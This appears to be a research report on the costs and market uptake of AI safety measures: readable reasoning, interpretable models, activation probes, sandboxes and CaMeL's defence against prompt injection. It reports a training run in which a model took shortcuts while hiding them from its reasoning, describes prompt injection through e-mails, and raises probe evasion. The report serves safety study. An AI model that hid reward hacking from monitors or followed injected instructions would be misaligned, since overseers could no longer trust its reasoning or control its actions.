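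Readability required no sacrifice here, although the calculation alone would have suggested that it did. A company that had rejected diffusion because of the first figure would have given up a faster design for no good reason. The second figure depends on accepting the intermediate tokens as a fair account of the model's state, which is the kind of judgement that Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn about.

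An overseer could also understand each snapshot and still not see how the model got from one to the next. In a normal chain of thought, later steps follow from earlier ones, but a diffusion model can change every word in every round. The researchers found early signs that it sometimes settles a later part of its reasoning before an earlier part. Even so, DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4 in their tests.

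### When training penalises honest reasoning

A company can also lose readable reasoning without changing the architecture. In October 2026, Google described a small training run, not part of any product, that penalized a model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without doing the task properly. The penalty was also mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the safety documentation for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

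By the end of training, the model used words associated with shortcuts 61% less often in its reasoning, but features of its solutions that tend to go with shortcuts had become 26% more common. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was behaving better. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

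Other companies have made the same kind of mistake. According to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the nonprofit research group Redwood Research, OpenAI trained some of its recent models with AI graders that could see the models' chains of thought, and Anthropic also accidentally graded reasoning while training several of its models. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of its own case, which found little sign that the grading had made the models' reasoning harder to monitor. Accidental grading may therefore do less harm in some training runs than in Google's.

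If customers could read a model's reasoning, they would complain when it was rude, muddled or alarming, and the developer would have a commercial reason to train those qualities out. Hiding the reasoning removes that incentive, but the text could still change for other reasons. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, warns that heavy reinforcement learning may by itself make the text drift away from clear English, and that some models already use words in odd ways.

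It may also be possible to train models to be easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the answer that follows. This improved monitorability in all three of the models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. The method uses no monitor during training, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. But it adds a step to the training of every new model, and customers wouldn't see the benefit.

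### A norm for when all else is equal

In July 2025, before the Astra dispute, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other organisations published a joint warning, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which called the ability to read a model's reasoning a new but fragile opportunity. Pachocki was among them. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the researchers asked developers to report the kind of changes that The Information later described.

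The Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 brief turned the warning into recommendations for the industry. It says developers should publish tests of how well people can monitor their models. "All else equal", they should also avoid training chains of thought to look nice, and should prefer architectures that have to write down long reasoning, at least until methods for reading a model's internals give as much insight. The brief adds that other considerations may override this advice. For example, process supervision might be worth having even if it makes chains of thought less reliable.

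Taken literally, "all else equal" limits the recommendation to designs that cost the same and work equally well, so a company never has to give up savings to follow it. If looping cuts the cost of training by 10%, for example, the recommendation no longer settles the choice. The brief goes slightly further in one passage, suggesting that a developer might turn down a small gain in capability that made the reasoning much less legible. But it doesn't say how large a gain would justify how much lost legibility, so a company could adopt almost any design and still say that it had weighed the tradeoff.

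A company's own interests may protect readable reasoning better than the norm does. Suppose looping would save $100m on a training run but weaken monitoring enough to cause $500m of expected harm, of which the company would bear 10%. By the adoption rule, keeping the readable design gives the company 0 − 100 + 50, or −$50m, so it would loop. But if the company relies on monitoring to decide when a model is safe to release, and weaker monitoring would delay the launch at a cost of $200m, keeping the readable design gives it 200 − 100 + 50, or +$150m.

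OpenAI may be in the second position. Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring the company's primary bet for checking whether its alignment methods work, and he expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how far developers can trust their monitoring. That gives OpenAI a strong reason to limit looping, but only if it would delay a model it couldn't monitor. A competitor that would release such a model anyway wouldn't face that delay, so it lacks this reason to limit looping.

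The norm is also hard to enforce because outsiders can't see whether a company is following it. The public learned of Astra's design from a leak, and Pachocki responded by comparing it with GPT-4, whose depth OpenAI has never published. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a standard way to calculate the figure, to support a proposal that companies disclose how far their architectures allow latent reasoning. Disclosure would be a small burden. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' calculator takes a few seconds, though it overstates the depth by about 28%, and publishing one number would reveal little about the rest of a design. To answer Greenblatt's question about the dial, a company would have to report the greatest depth at which its model works well, not just the depth it currently uses.

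Kokotajlo has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications. In *Suspicious Minds*, the lawyers Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) take a firmer position than the Forum, arguing that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. Limiting depth alone would not achieve that, since better pretraining lets models do more within the same depth. A standard would also have to set a minimum score on monitorability tests, and a company whose best model failed them would have to withhold it while its rivals kept selling theirs.

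## Language models built to be interpretable

Even an accurate chain of thought omits any reasoning a model does without writing it down, and newer models can do more of this unwritten reasoning. Some researchers therefore want people to be able to interpret the network itself. They can design a model to be interpretable from the start or add tools to an ordinary one. Companies have started to use the added tools in their products, but the interpretable designs have few known buyers.

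### Why ordinary models are hard to read

The layers of a language model contain neurons, units that each compute one number for every token. A single neuron may respond to Korean text, legal citations and web addresses, and each of these also affects many other neurons. This makes it hard for an engineer to track an idea such as "poison" by watching one neuron.

The usual explanation is superposition. A network can store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several neurons and letting the patterns overlap. For example, two neurons could hold three concepts.

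| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a concept, the next layer multiplies the two neurons' values by that concept's pattern and adds the results. When only A is present, the check for A gives 1 and the checks for B and C both give −0.5, which the network can treat as zero. This works well as long as the concepts rarely appear together, because when A and B are both present, the checks for A and B each give only 0.5. But a person who sees −0.5 on neuron 1 can't tell whether B or C is present, and real models have thousands of overlapping patterns.

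### Sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent this overlap by removing most of the connections. A neuron with few connections has little opportunity to take part in unrelated computations. They trained small models on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights (the strengths of the connections) and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was not zero.

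They then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, meaning the smallest part of the network that could still do the task. To find it, they froze more and more of the network at its average values until performance began to drop. The circuits in sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. When the researchers deleted only the circuit, the model could no longer do the task properly.

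One circuit in the sparse model closes quotation marks in Python code, where a piece of text can open with a single or a double mark but must close with the same kind. One neuron becomes active at any opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections.

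Reading a circuit can also reveal faults. One circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 100 tokens only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long enough list would cause the model to close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

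The researchers spent about a day interpreting each of three circuits by hand, and these were among the simplest. Their circuits for harder tasks still contained neurons that served several functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since found that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the surviving weights individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

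These models need too much computation to be viable products. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of comparable ability, both to train and to run. On Leike's measure, that is a safety tax of roughly 10,000% to 100,000%. He thought a tax of 1,000% might be tolerable for a system used only for alignment research, so sparse models need too much computation even for that. Better software could reduce the gap, but scattered zeros save little time on chips designed to multiply whole grids of numbers, which is another example of the hardware lottery. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable ordinary ones.

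They would instead use sparse models to study ordinary ones. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal numbers. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change back, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A company could in principle build a sparse partner for one narrow behaviour, such as deception, and leave its commercial model unchanged.

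### Routing predictions through named concepts

Concept-based models keep their dense connections but pass information through units that people have named. A model that identifies birds, for example, might first estimate wing colour and beak shape, then predict the species from those estimates alone. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that strict versions often lose accuracy because the list of concepts may leave out something the task needs.

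The start-up Guide Labs relaxed this restriction in Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model released in February 2026. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built it. Software tagged millions of documents and merged the tags into about 33,000 concepts, such as "gradient descent" or "Mediterranean cuisine". Another model then used these concepts to label over a trillion tokens of training text.

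Steerling's transformer layers work much like those in other language models. Just before the model chooses a word, a concept module splits the model's internal state into named concepts, about 100,000 other concepts discovered during training, and a residual for everything else. Each of these raises or lowers the score of every word the model could choose, and each word's final score is exactly the sum of these contributions.

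Suppose "lion" scores 5.0, of which 2.2 comes from "wildlife", 1.3 from "African geography", 0.9 from discovered concepts and 0.6 from the residual. Concepts account for 4.4 of the 5.0, or 88%. Removing "wildlife" would lower the score to 2.8, and the model would probably output a different word.

Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), put the actual share that passes through concepts at over 84% on average, and the later technical report put it at about 88%. Both figures include the discovered concepts, which nobody had named beforehand, so the share for named concepts alone is smaller. Removing the residual from the finished model had little effect on several tests, but when Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller trial version without it, that version performed so much worse that they kept the residual in Steerling.

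With this design, a user can see which topics contributed to a word, but much less about how the model arrived at those topics. The concept module comes after the transformer's layers, which do most of the computation and are still dense. A list of topics may explain why an answer mentions lions, but not why the model gave bad advice.

A concept's label may also be incomplete. During training, a model can improve its predictions by encoding extra information in a concept's value, which researchers call leakage. If the value for "wildlife" also rose slightly whenever the user seemed to be a child, the display would still show only "wildlife". Guide Labs limits leakage by replacing the model's estimates with the correct labels for part of the training. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that developers can't prevent leakage altogether and should aim to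 control it.

A sceptical forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, suggested that training the units to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. But removing a concept does change what the model is likely to write, because the contributions add up to the final score. A more plausible problem is that a unit affects the decision but its label describes it inaccurately.

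### What the concept module costs

Guide Labs says that making a model interpretable need not make it less capable. To test this, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computation. They found that the module made predictions slightly worse, but that the difference stayed about the same as the models grew. The module accounts for about 4% of Steerling's parameters and would make up less than 1% of a much larger model.

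That would be a tiny penalty compared with the one for sparse transformers. But training Steerling took roughly a thousand times as much computation as the trials, and some problems appeared only at the larger scale. For example, the named and discovered concepts began to carry overlapping information in the last third of its main training run. For the full-sized model, the company published a comparison with other organisations' models, not with an identical model without the module. The scores below come from Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary of the technical report.

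| Model | Training computation compared with Steerling | Average score on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 |

The six rivals average 57.8, so Steerling is about 11% behind, close to the 10% that Guide Labs reports. The company also describes Steerling as ahead of models trained on comparable compute budgets. Steerling beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but LLaDA, another diffusion model trained with about as much computation as those two, scored 10 points higher than Steerling. Differences in training data affect the scores, so the scores can't show how much the concept module lowers performance. The rivals were also at least a year old, and customers in 2026 could choose much better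 models.

Guide Labs' main commercial argument is that customers can steer the model by turning concepts up or down without retraining it. Madsen and colleagues tested this with 72 concepts on the model near the end of its main training run. They used a language model to score, from 0 to 2, how strongly each concept appeared in the text and how well the text read.

| Method | Concept present | Quality of text |
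|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Turning up the concept inside the model | 1.07 | 0.97 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than simply asking for it, but the text was much worse, and asking worked better overall. Steering also failed on less common concepts, and roughly a third never became active however strongly the researchers pushed them. Guide Labs attributed this to the model having no practice with steering during training, and added a steering phase to a later stage.

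At least one outside study has tested Steerling. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) compared attempts to correct errors in Steerling with similar attempts in Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model. Overall, it concluded that such methods could not correct a model's errors, even when the model's internal numbers represented the relevant information almost perfectly. One study can't show that concept steering never works, but this one weakens the case for buying a less capable model to control it.

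In June 2026 Guide Labs launched Clarity, a chatbot based on Steerling that displays the concepts behind each part of an answer. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) offered it as an invitation-only research preview and asked interested companies to get in touch. In one demonstration, the model describes a computer scientist as a man, and suppressing the concept "Person-Role Nouns" makes the description gender-neutral. Plant and Guo say this gives more confidence in using the chatbot to support hiring, but a model can stop writing "he" and still favour men when it ranks applicants.

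Plant and Guo don't name a paying customer, and no post listed on Guide Labs' site up to 29 October 2026 has a title announcing one. The company may have customers it hasn't named, but the public record contains no clear evidence of sales.

### Probes in commercial products

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal numbers to detect one thing, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. To build the simplest kind, a developer collects examples of harmful and harmless prompts and finds a weight for each internal number, so that the weighted total is high for the harmful ones. The model already computes these numbers when it processes a prompt, so the probe adds almost no computation. Developers can add one to a finished model without retraining it.

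*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect cyberattack requests. The probes had to work on very long prompts. A simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so one harmful request among 900,000 tokens of ordinary code hardly changes the result. The main design instead averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

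They compared the probes with Gemini models that read each prompt and judged whether it was harmful. The overall error in the last column weights false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because a product that often blocks innocent users would lose customers.

| Detector | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks that another AI had disguised | Overall error |
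|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.4% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Main probe | 0.7% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Simple averaging probe | 1.1% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |

The main probe made somewhat more errors overall than the two language models but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The best results came from having the probe handle clear cases and pass doubtful ones to Flash. This combination could achieve a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

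If a company spends $100m a year running its model, and checking every prompt with an equally capable model would cost another $100m, the tax is 100% by Leike's measure. At the ratios Kramár and colleagues report, the combined detector would cost about $2m, and the probe alone less than $10,000. A company can accept either cost even if the safer product brings in no extra revenue. Google has put probes of this kind into public versions of Gemini.

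Probes reveal much less than a readable design would. According to Madsen and colleagues, a probe shows that information is present in a model but doesn't show that the model uses it. Each probe also detects only what its developers trained it to find. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, a November 2026 paper on similar probes, notes that extending them to biological weapons would require new training data, policies and tests. The paper leaves open whether a probe would still work if the model itself tried to evade it.

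Even so, probes are more mature than other ways of looking inside models. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor et al., 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, found that companies were starting to use simple probes in products, but that more advanced methods were not ready for most safety-critical uses.

### What buyers pay for

Goodfire, founded in 2024, sells tools for examining and changing existing models. Its February funding round valued it at $1.25bn, and its investors included the software company Salesforce and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). Anthropic had invested in an earlier round, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*.

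Goodfire describes its main product as a "model design environment", which customers use to learn what a model has picked up from its data, improve how it behaves and monitor it in use. PYMNTS's *Goodfire Raises $150 Million to Better Understand AI* also describes Ember, a platform that gives customers direct access to a model's neurons. The company has worked with the Japanese internet group Rakuten on detecting personal information in users' messages, and with the Arc Institute and the Mayo Clinic on models of biology and medicine. The jobs site Simplify says Goodfire's tools entered companies' working systems through an October 2026 launch by Baseten, which runs AI models for businesses.

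The size of these investments reflects investors' expectations rather than current revenue, but Goodfire's products and partners give some idea of where the demand is.

Debugging probably has the broadest appeal. A company whose chatbot keeps making the same mistake loses money until someone finds the cause, so it has reason to pay for help. But it needs that help with the model it already uses. Replacing the model with a more interpretable but weaker one could cause more mistakes than it fixed.

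Scientific discovery gives buyers a stronger reason to look deep inside a model. A network trained on DNA may have found patterns that biologists don't know about, and a drug company could profit from learning them. Simplify reports that a Goodfire tool has scored 4.2 million entries in ClinVar, a public database of human genetic variants. Named concepts are less useful for discovery, because people can only name what they already know. Guide Labs' discovered concepts might help, and the company has published work on models of single cells. This research could improve methods that safety researchers also need, but a tool that works on a DNA model may not work on a chatbot that deceives people.

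Legal compliance should be the strongest commercial reason to adopt readable designs, since Amodei described opacity as a legal barrier in mortgage lending. But US lenders can already satisfy the law with interpretable credit models or a good post hoc tool. A list of topics from Steerling might not meet lenders' duty to state the factors they actually scored. Rakuten needed only a reliable detector to address its privacy problem.

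Safety that prevents harm to outsiders has few direct buyers. The main ones are AI companies themselves, and Google's choice of probes suggests that they look for a detector cheap enough to run on every prompt. Their customers benefit little from such a detector, except that a better one causes them fewer false alarms.

### Whether cheap tools remove the demand

Companies do pay for interpretability, but mostly for tools that work on ordinary models, and these tools can make readable designs harder to sell. Suppose a company would gain $10m a year from fully understanding its model, and a readable design would cost it $5m more than an ordinary one. With no alternative, it would choose the readable design and come out $5m ahead. But if a $100,000 probe provides $6m of the benefit, the company comes out $5.9m ahead by keeping its ordinary model. The readable design would provide $4m more benefit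 than the probe but cost $4.9m more.

Something similar happened in lending, where post hoc explanation tools let lenders keep complex models that they might otherwise have had to simplify. Chains of thought are another easy substitute for interpretable design, because companies already have their models produce them to get better answers.

Buyers may also overestimate how much a partial tool covers. Google could measure how many known attacks its probe missed, but no company can do the same for dangers that nobody has thought to look for. A readable design might reveal such dangers, but a customer comparing two products would not see that advantage until something went wrong.

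Cheap tools could help readable designs in the long run. Companies that use them gain staff who know how to look inside models, and managers may learn from the tools' failures what they can't do. Taylor and colleagues expect several current methods of oversight, including reading chains of thought, to become less reliable unless developers intervene. If companies could then no longer show that their models were safe to release, they would have a reason to pay more for a readable one. But they might also buy more probes or release the models anyway.

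An interpretable design has a much better chance of spreading if it carries almost no penalty, so Guide Labs' claim of a small, fixed penalty matters more than Steerling's current sales. A large developer could test that claim by training two models of Steerling's size that differ only in whether they include the concept module. Steerling's main training run used about 161,000 GPU-hours, so at an assumed $2 an hour, computing for both models would cost around $640,000.

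## AI agents with limited powers

A company that can't follow a model's reasoning can still restrict what the model is able to do. The most restrictive proposal is that AI should only give advice and leave every action to people. Customers have mostly preferred AI that acts, but some narrower limits have become popular because they make agents less tiresome to use.

### Tools and agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers could build very capable AI as a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the decision to the user. He said a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but the tool then explains the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could keep the calculation separate from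 the action in most software, and that AI in "tool mode" would be extremely useful and far safer than an agent.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen predicted that the market would prefer agents. One reason is that people are slow. Suppose an AI system takes ten minutes to prepare a piece of work and a person takes another ten to check it. Dropping the check would make the job twice as fast. If a better model prepares the work in one minute, dropping the check cuts the total from 11 minutes to one, making the job 11 times as fast. The incentive to remove the person therefore grows as AI improves.

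The person's contribution may also shrink. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won by exploiting the mistakes of the humans on the other team, some of which were misclicks. Keeping a person in charge does not guarantee safety, because people who rely on a tool can lose the skill to check it, much as drivers follow a navigation app without thinking.

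Gwern's other reason is that a system that can act learns better, because it can choose what to look at next. Suppose there is a break somewhere along a cable with 1,024 test points. A system that picks its own tests can halve the remaining stretch each time and find the break in ten tests. A system given tests in random order would need nearly 700 on average. The same advantage applies when a system chooses which data to train on, how long to think about a question or when to search the web.

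Gwern added a short proof that the best agent can never perform worse than the best tool, since an agent that takes no actions except answering questions is a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and it concerns only performance. A buyer who would have to pay for an agent's rare but expensive mistakes might still choose the tool, and Gwern allowed that regulation and fear of disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents.

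### Bounded services and the Scientist AI

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, each with a defined task and limited time and computing power. One might translate documents and another might design circuits. Customers could combine these services to do almost anything, without relying on one agent that pursued long-term aims of its own.

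His model also offers an answer to the argument about learning. Drexler distinguished the process of developing an AI system from the resulting product. Developers can use AI services to help them run experiments and choose training data without making the finished product an agent. Companies already have commercial reasons to work this way, since a service with one job is easier to test and replace.

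Drexler did not think this made agents harmless. He later wrote that the importance of concerns about agents was "assumed, not debated", in a statement quoted in the forum post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*. The post argues that anyone who can build a safe, capable system could probably use the same methods to build a dangerous agent. Good services might therefore win most of the market without preventing someone from building such an agent.

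Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, went further than Drexler in removing agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the available data and estimate how likely each one is. The other part would use all the theories together to answer questions.

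Suppose someone asks whether a proposed action is safe. The chance of harm is 1% under a theory with a 90% probability of being right and 40% under a rival theory with a 10% probability. A system that used only the more likely theory would estimate the chance of harm at 1%. The Scientist AI would weight both theories by their probabilities and estimate it at 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40%, or 4.9%.

A company could sell a non-agentic system to customers who want agents by using it as a guardrail. The Scientist AI would judge each action the company's agent proposes and block any whose chance of harm is too high. It would need to be accurate and cheap enough to run alongside the agent, but it would not need to be as useful as the agent. It would still have to compete with much simpler detectors, such as the probes that Google has put into Gemini.

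Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea, with about $30m in donations. By December 2026, no Scientist AI was competing with the agents that the leading companies sell. LawZero has little funding compared with those companies, so the lack of a rival product is weak evidence of whether the design could work, but it does suggest that investors did not see the design as a profitable alternative to agents.

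In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) were pessimistic about such designs in an open market. They expected bounded systems to carry a safety tax, because internet access and more computing power make a system more capable and more attractive to customers. They proposed a worldwide moratorium on advanced AI development outside a single international body, which would work on safer architectures without commercial rivals.

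### How the forecasts turned out

Gwern was right about the direction of the market. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied how people use Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work. Active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

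OpenAI's own staff offer the most direct comparison between AI that advises and AI that acts, because they can use either ChatGPT or Codex at work. Codex has largely replaced ChatGPT for them, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* that nearly all of them use it. Employees of the company that makes an agent are not typical customers. Johnston and colleagues found lower and more uneven use elsewhere, but the shift was in the same direction. The reason may simply be that companies make AI agentic because their users want it, as *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests.

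Gwern's argument about learning has a more mixed record. GPT-3 got nearly all of its ability from predicting a fixed collection of text, and the reinforcement learning that turned it into InstructGPT took little extra computing. For several years, prediction was the most efficient way to make models more capable. Training by trial and error became much more important with reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1-Zero. The argument looks stronger now than it did in 2022, though these models still depend on what they learned from static text.

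Drexler's forecast was also partly right. A typical coding agent gets one job, works on it for minutes or hours, and returns the result. More than 10% of Codex users run at least three agents at once at some point each week, which looks more like a manager assigning separate jobs than like one AI system running a business. These agents act, so they are not tools in Karnofsky's sense, but their tasks have an end, and a company can set limits on each one.

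### Sandboxes that save time

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on a programmer's own computer, where a bad command could delete files or send private data to a stranger. To reduce this risk, Anthropic at first had the agent ask permission before running most commands. According to Anthropic, frequent requests slow people down and cause "approval fatigue", in which users click "approve" without paying much attention. Requests approved this way give users little protection.

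In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox that lets the user decide in advance which folders the agent may change and which internet addresses it may contact. The agent needs permission only to go beyond those limits. The operating system enforces them, so they do not depend on the model's judgement. Anthropic reported that the sandbox cut permission requests by 84% in the company's own use. InfoQ (2025) described the feature as a response to the weaknesses of constantly asking users for approval.

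If a programmer normally sees 50 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds, the requests take 25 minutes a day. Cutting them by 84% leaves eight, which take four minutes. That saves 21 minutes a day, or $35 for a programmer who costs $100 an hour. The sandbox uses hardly any computing power, so its safety tax is negative. The programmer is also more likely to read eight requests than 50.

The sandbox makes coding agents both safer and more convenient, partly because it replaced a more burdensome safeguard, a person's attention. For Chrome's Rust code, by contrast, the sandbox was itself the burdensome safeguard. Coding also suits a sandbox because the agent rarely needs anything outside the project it is working on. The person who installs the sandbox also owns the files it protects, and so gets most of the benefit.

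A sandbox saves no time for users who would otherwise work without any safeguard, such as those who use Claude Code's setting to skip all permission requests. It may also block downloads that a program needs if they come from an address that isn't on the allowed list.

A sandbox also limits damage but does not prevent it. Anthropic warns that an agent with any outgoing internet connection could still leak whatever it can read, and that the agent can still damage the project it has permission to edit. The built-in sandbox restricts only the commands the agent runs through the command line, and some of its other tools work outside the sandbox. To restrict those too, a user must run the whole program in a container or a virtual machine, which takes more effort to set up.

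### Separating instructions from data

A sandbox cannot stop an agent from using its permitted powers for the wrong purpose. An AI office assistant, for example, has to read and send e-mails, and some of the e-mails it reads come from strangers. Language models receive their user's instructions and everything else as one stream of text, so they may follow an instruction in a stranger's message as if it came from the user. Developers can train models to do this less often, but training does not rule it out.

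*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, presents CaMeL, a design that deals with prompt injection by dividing the work. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to send Ana the budget mentioned in Tuesday's meeting notes.

1. A first model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program: open the notes, find the name of the budget file and Ana's address, then send the file to that address.
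2. A second model reads the notes and extracts the file name and the address. It has no power to send anything or to change the program.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before the file goes out, the software checks whether the user's rules allow that recipient to see it. If they don't, it blocks the message or asks the user.

Nothing in the notes can add a step to the program, because the first model finishes writing the program before the notes are opened. This protection works even if neither model recognises a suspicious sentence. It does not ensure that the notes are true, so the assistant could still report a false figure that somebody put in them.

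With its guarantees in place, CaMeL completed 77% of the office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an ordinary agent. Some requests are inherently difficult for the design, such as "do whatever is on the list Ana sent me", because the plan depends on text that the planning model isn't allowed to read.

CaMeL also typically used roughly 2.8 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent. Suppose a customer pays $1 per completed task, and computing costs 5 cents per attempted task for the ordinary agent and 14 cents for CaMeL.

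| Per 1,000 tasks attempted | Ordinary agent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $840 | $770 |
| Computing | $50 | $140 |
| Left over | $790 | $630 |

The safer design costs the seller $160 per 1,000 tasks. If one task in 100,000 would otherwise go wrong and cost the customer $20,000, the expected loss is $200 per 1,000 tasks, and a well-informed customer would pay enough extra to cover the difference. If only one task in a million went wrong, the expected loss would be $20, and the customer would choose the ordinary agent. So a bank might buy CaMeL for an assistant that moves money, but a student planning a holiday probably would not.

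Someone also has to write the rules about who may see what. Under strict rules, users have to answer more questions, which causes the approval fatigue that Anthropic's sandbox was meant to reduce.

### Paying a high tax on a few tasks

A company can reserve expensive safeguards for its riskiest tasks. If a safeguard makes a task ten times as expensive, but the company uses it only on the riskiest 1% of tasks, the average cost per task becomes 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10, or 1.09 times the original. That is an increase of 9%, compared with 900% if the company used the safeguard on every task. A safeguard that makes a task 100 times as expensive would add about 10% if the company used it on one task in a thousand. This could create a market for designs that are too slow or expensive for general use, such as a panel of separate models that must all approve an action.

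The arithmetic is right only if risky tasks take as much computing as the others. They may well take more, since moving a company's main database is more work than answering a question about it. If the risky 1% each take ten times as much computing as an ordinary task, the same tenfold safeguard adds 83% to total computing, not 9%.

The company also has to know which tasks are risky before it starts them. Suppose it runs a million equal tasks, of which 10,000 are risky, and uses an imperfect detector to separate the risky tasks from the rest.

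| Detector | Risky tasks missed | Harmless tasks flagged | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 9% |
| Catches 90%, flags 0.5% of harmless tasks | 1,000 | 4,950 | 13% |
| Catches 90%, flags 5% of harmless tasks | 1,000 | 49,500 | 53% |
| Catches 99%, flags 20% of harmless tasks | 100 | 198,000 | 187% |

Harmless tasks so outnumber risky ones that even a 5% rate of false alarms accounts for most of the extra cost. The most cautious detector in the table raises the tax from 9% to 187%, while the less cautious ones leave 1,000 risky tasks with only ordinary protection.

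A company can avoid some of this sorting by denying its ordinary agents the power to make payments or change safety systems, and routing every such action through one expensive, closely checked agent. Businesses protect bank accounts in a similar way. They give a few employees access and have everyone else send in a request, so they don't have to guess who might misuse the account. This arrangement works well for powers that the company can withhold, but an agent on the open internet may find powers that nobody meant to give it.

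### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI gave an experimental model a research question during internal training and evaluation. The model had to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, according to the company's description quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). OpenAI uses many such questions to teach models to find and interpret public information. It did not intend to release this model, which lacked the full safeguards of the company's products.

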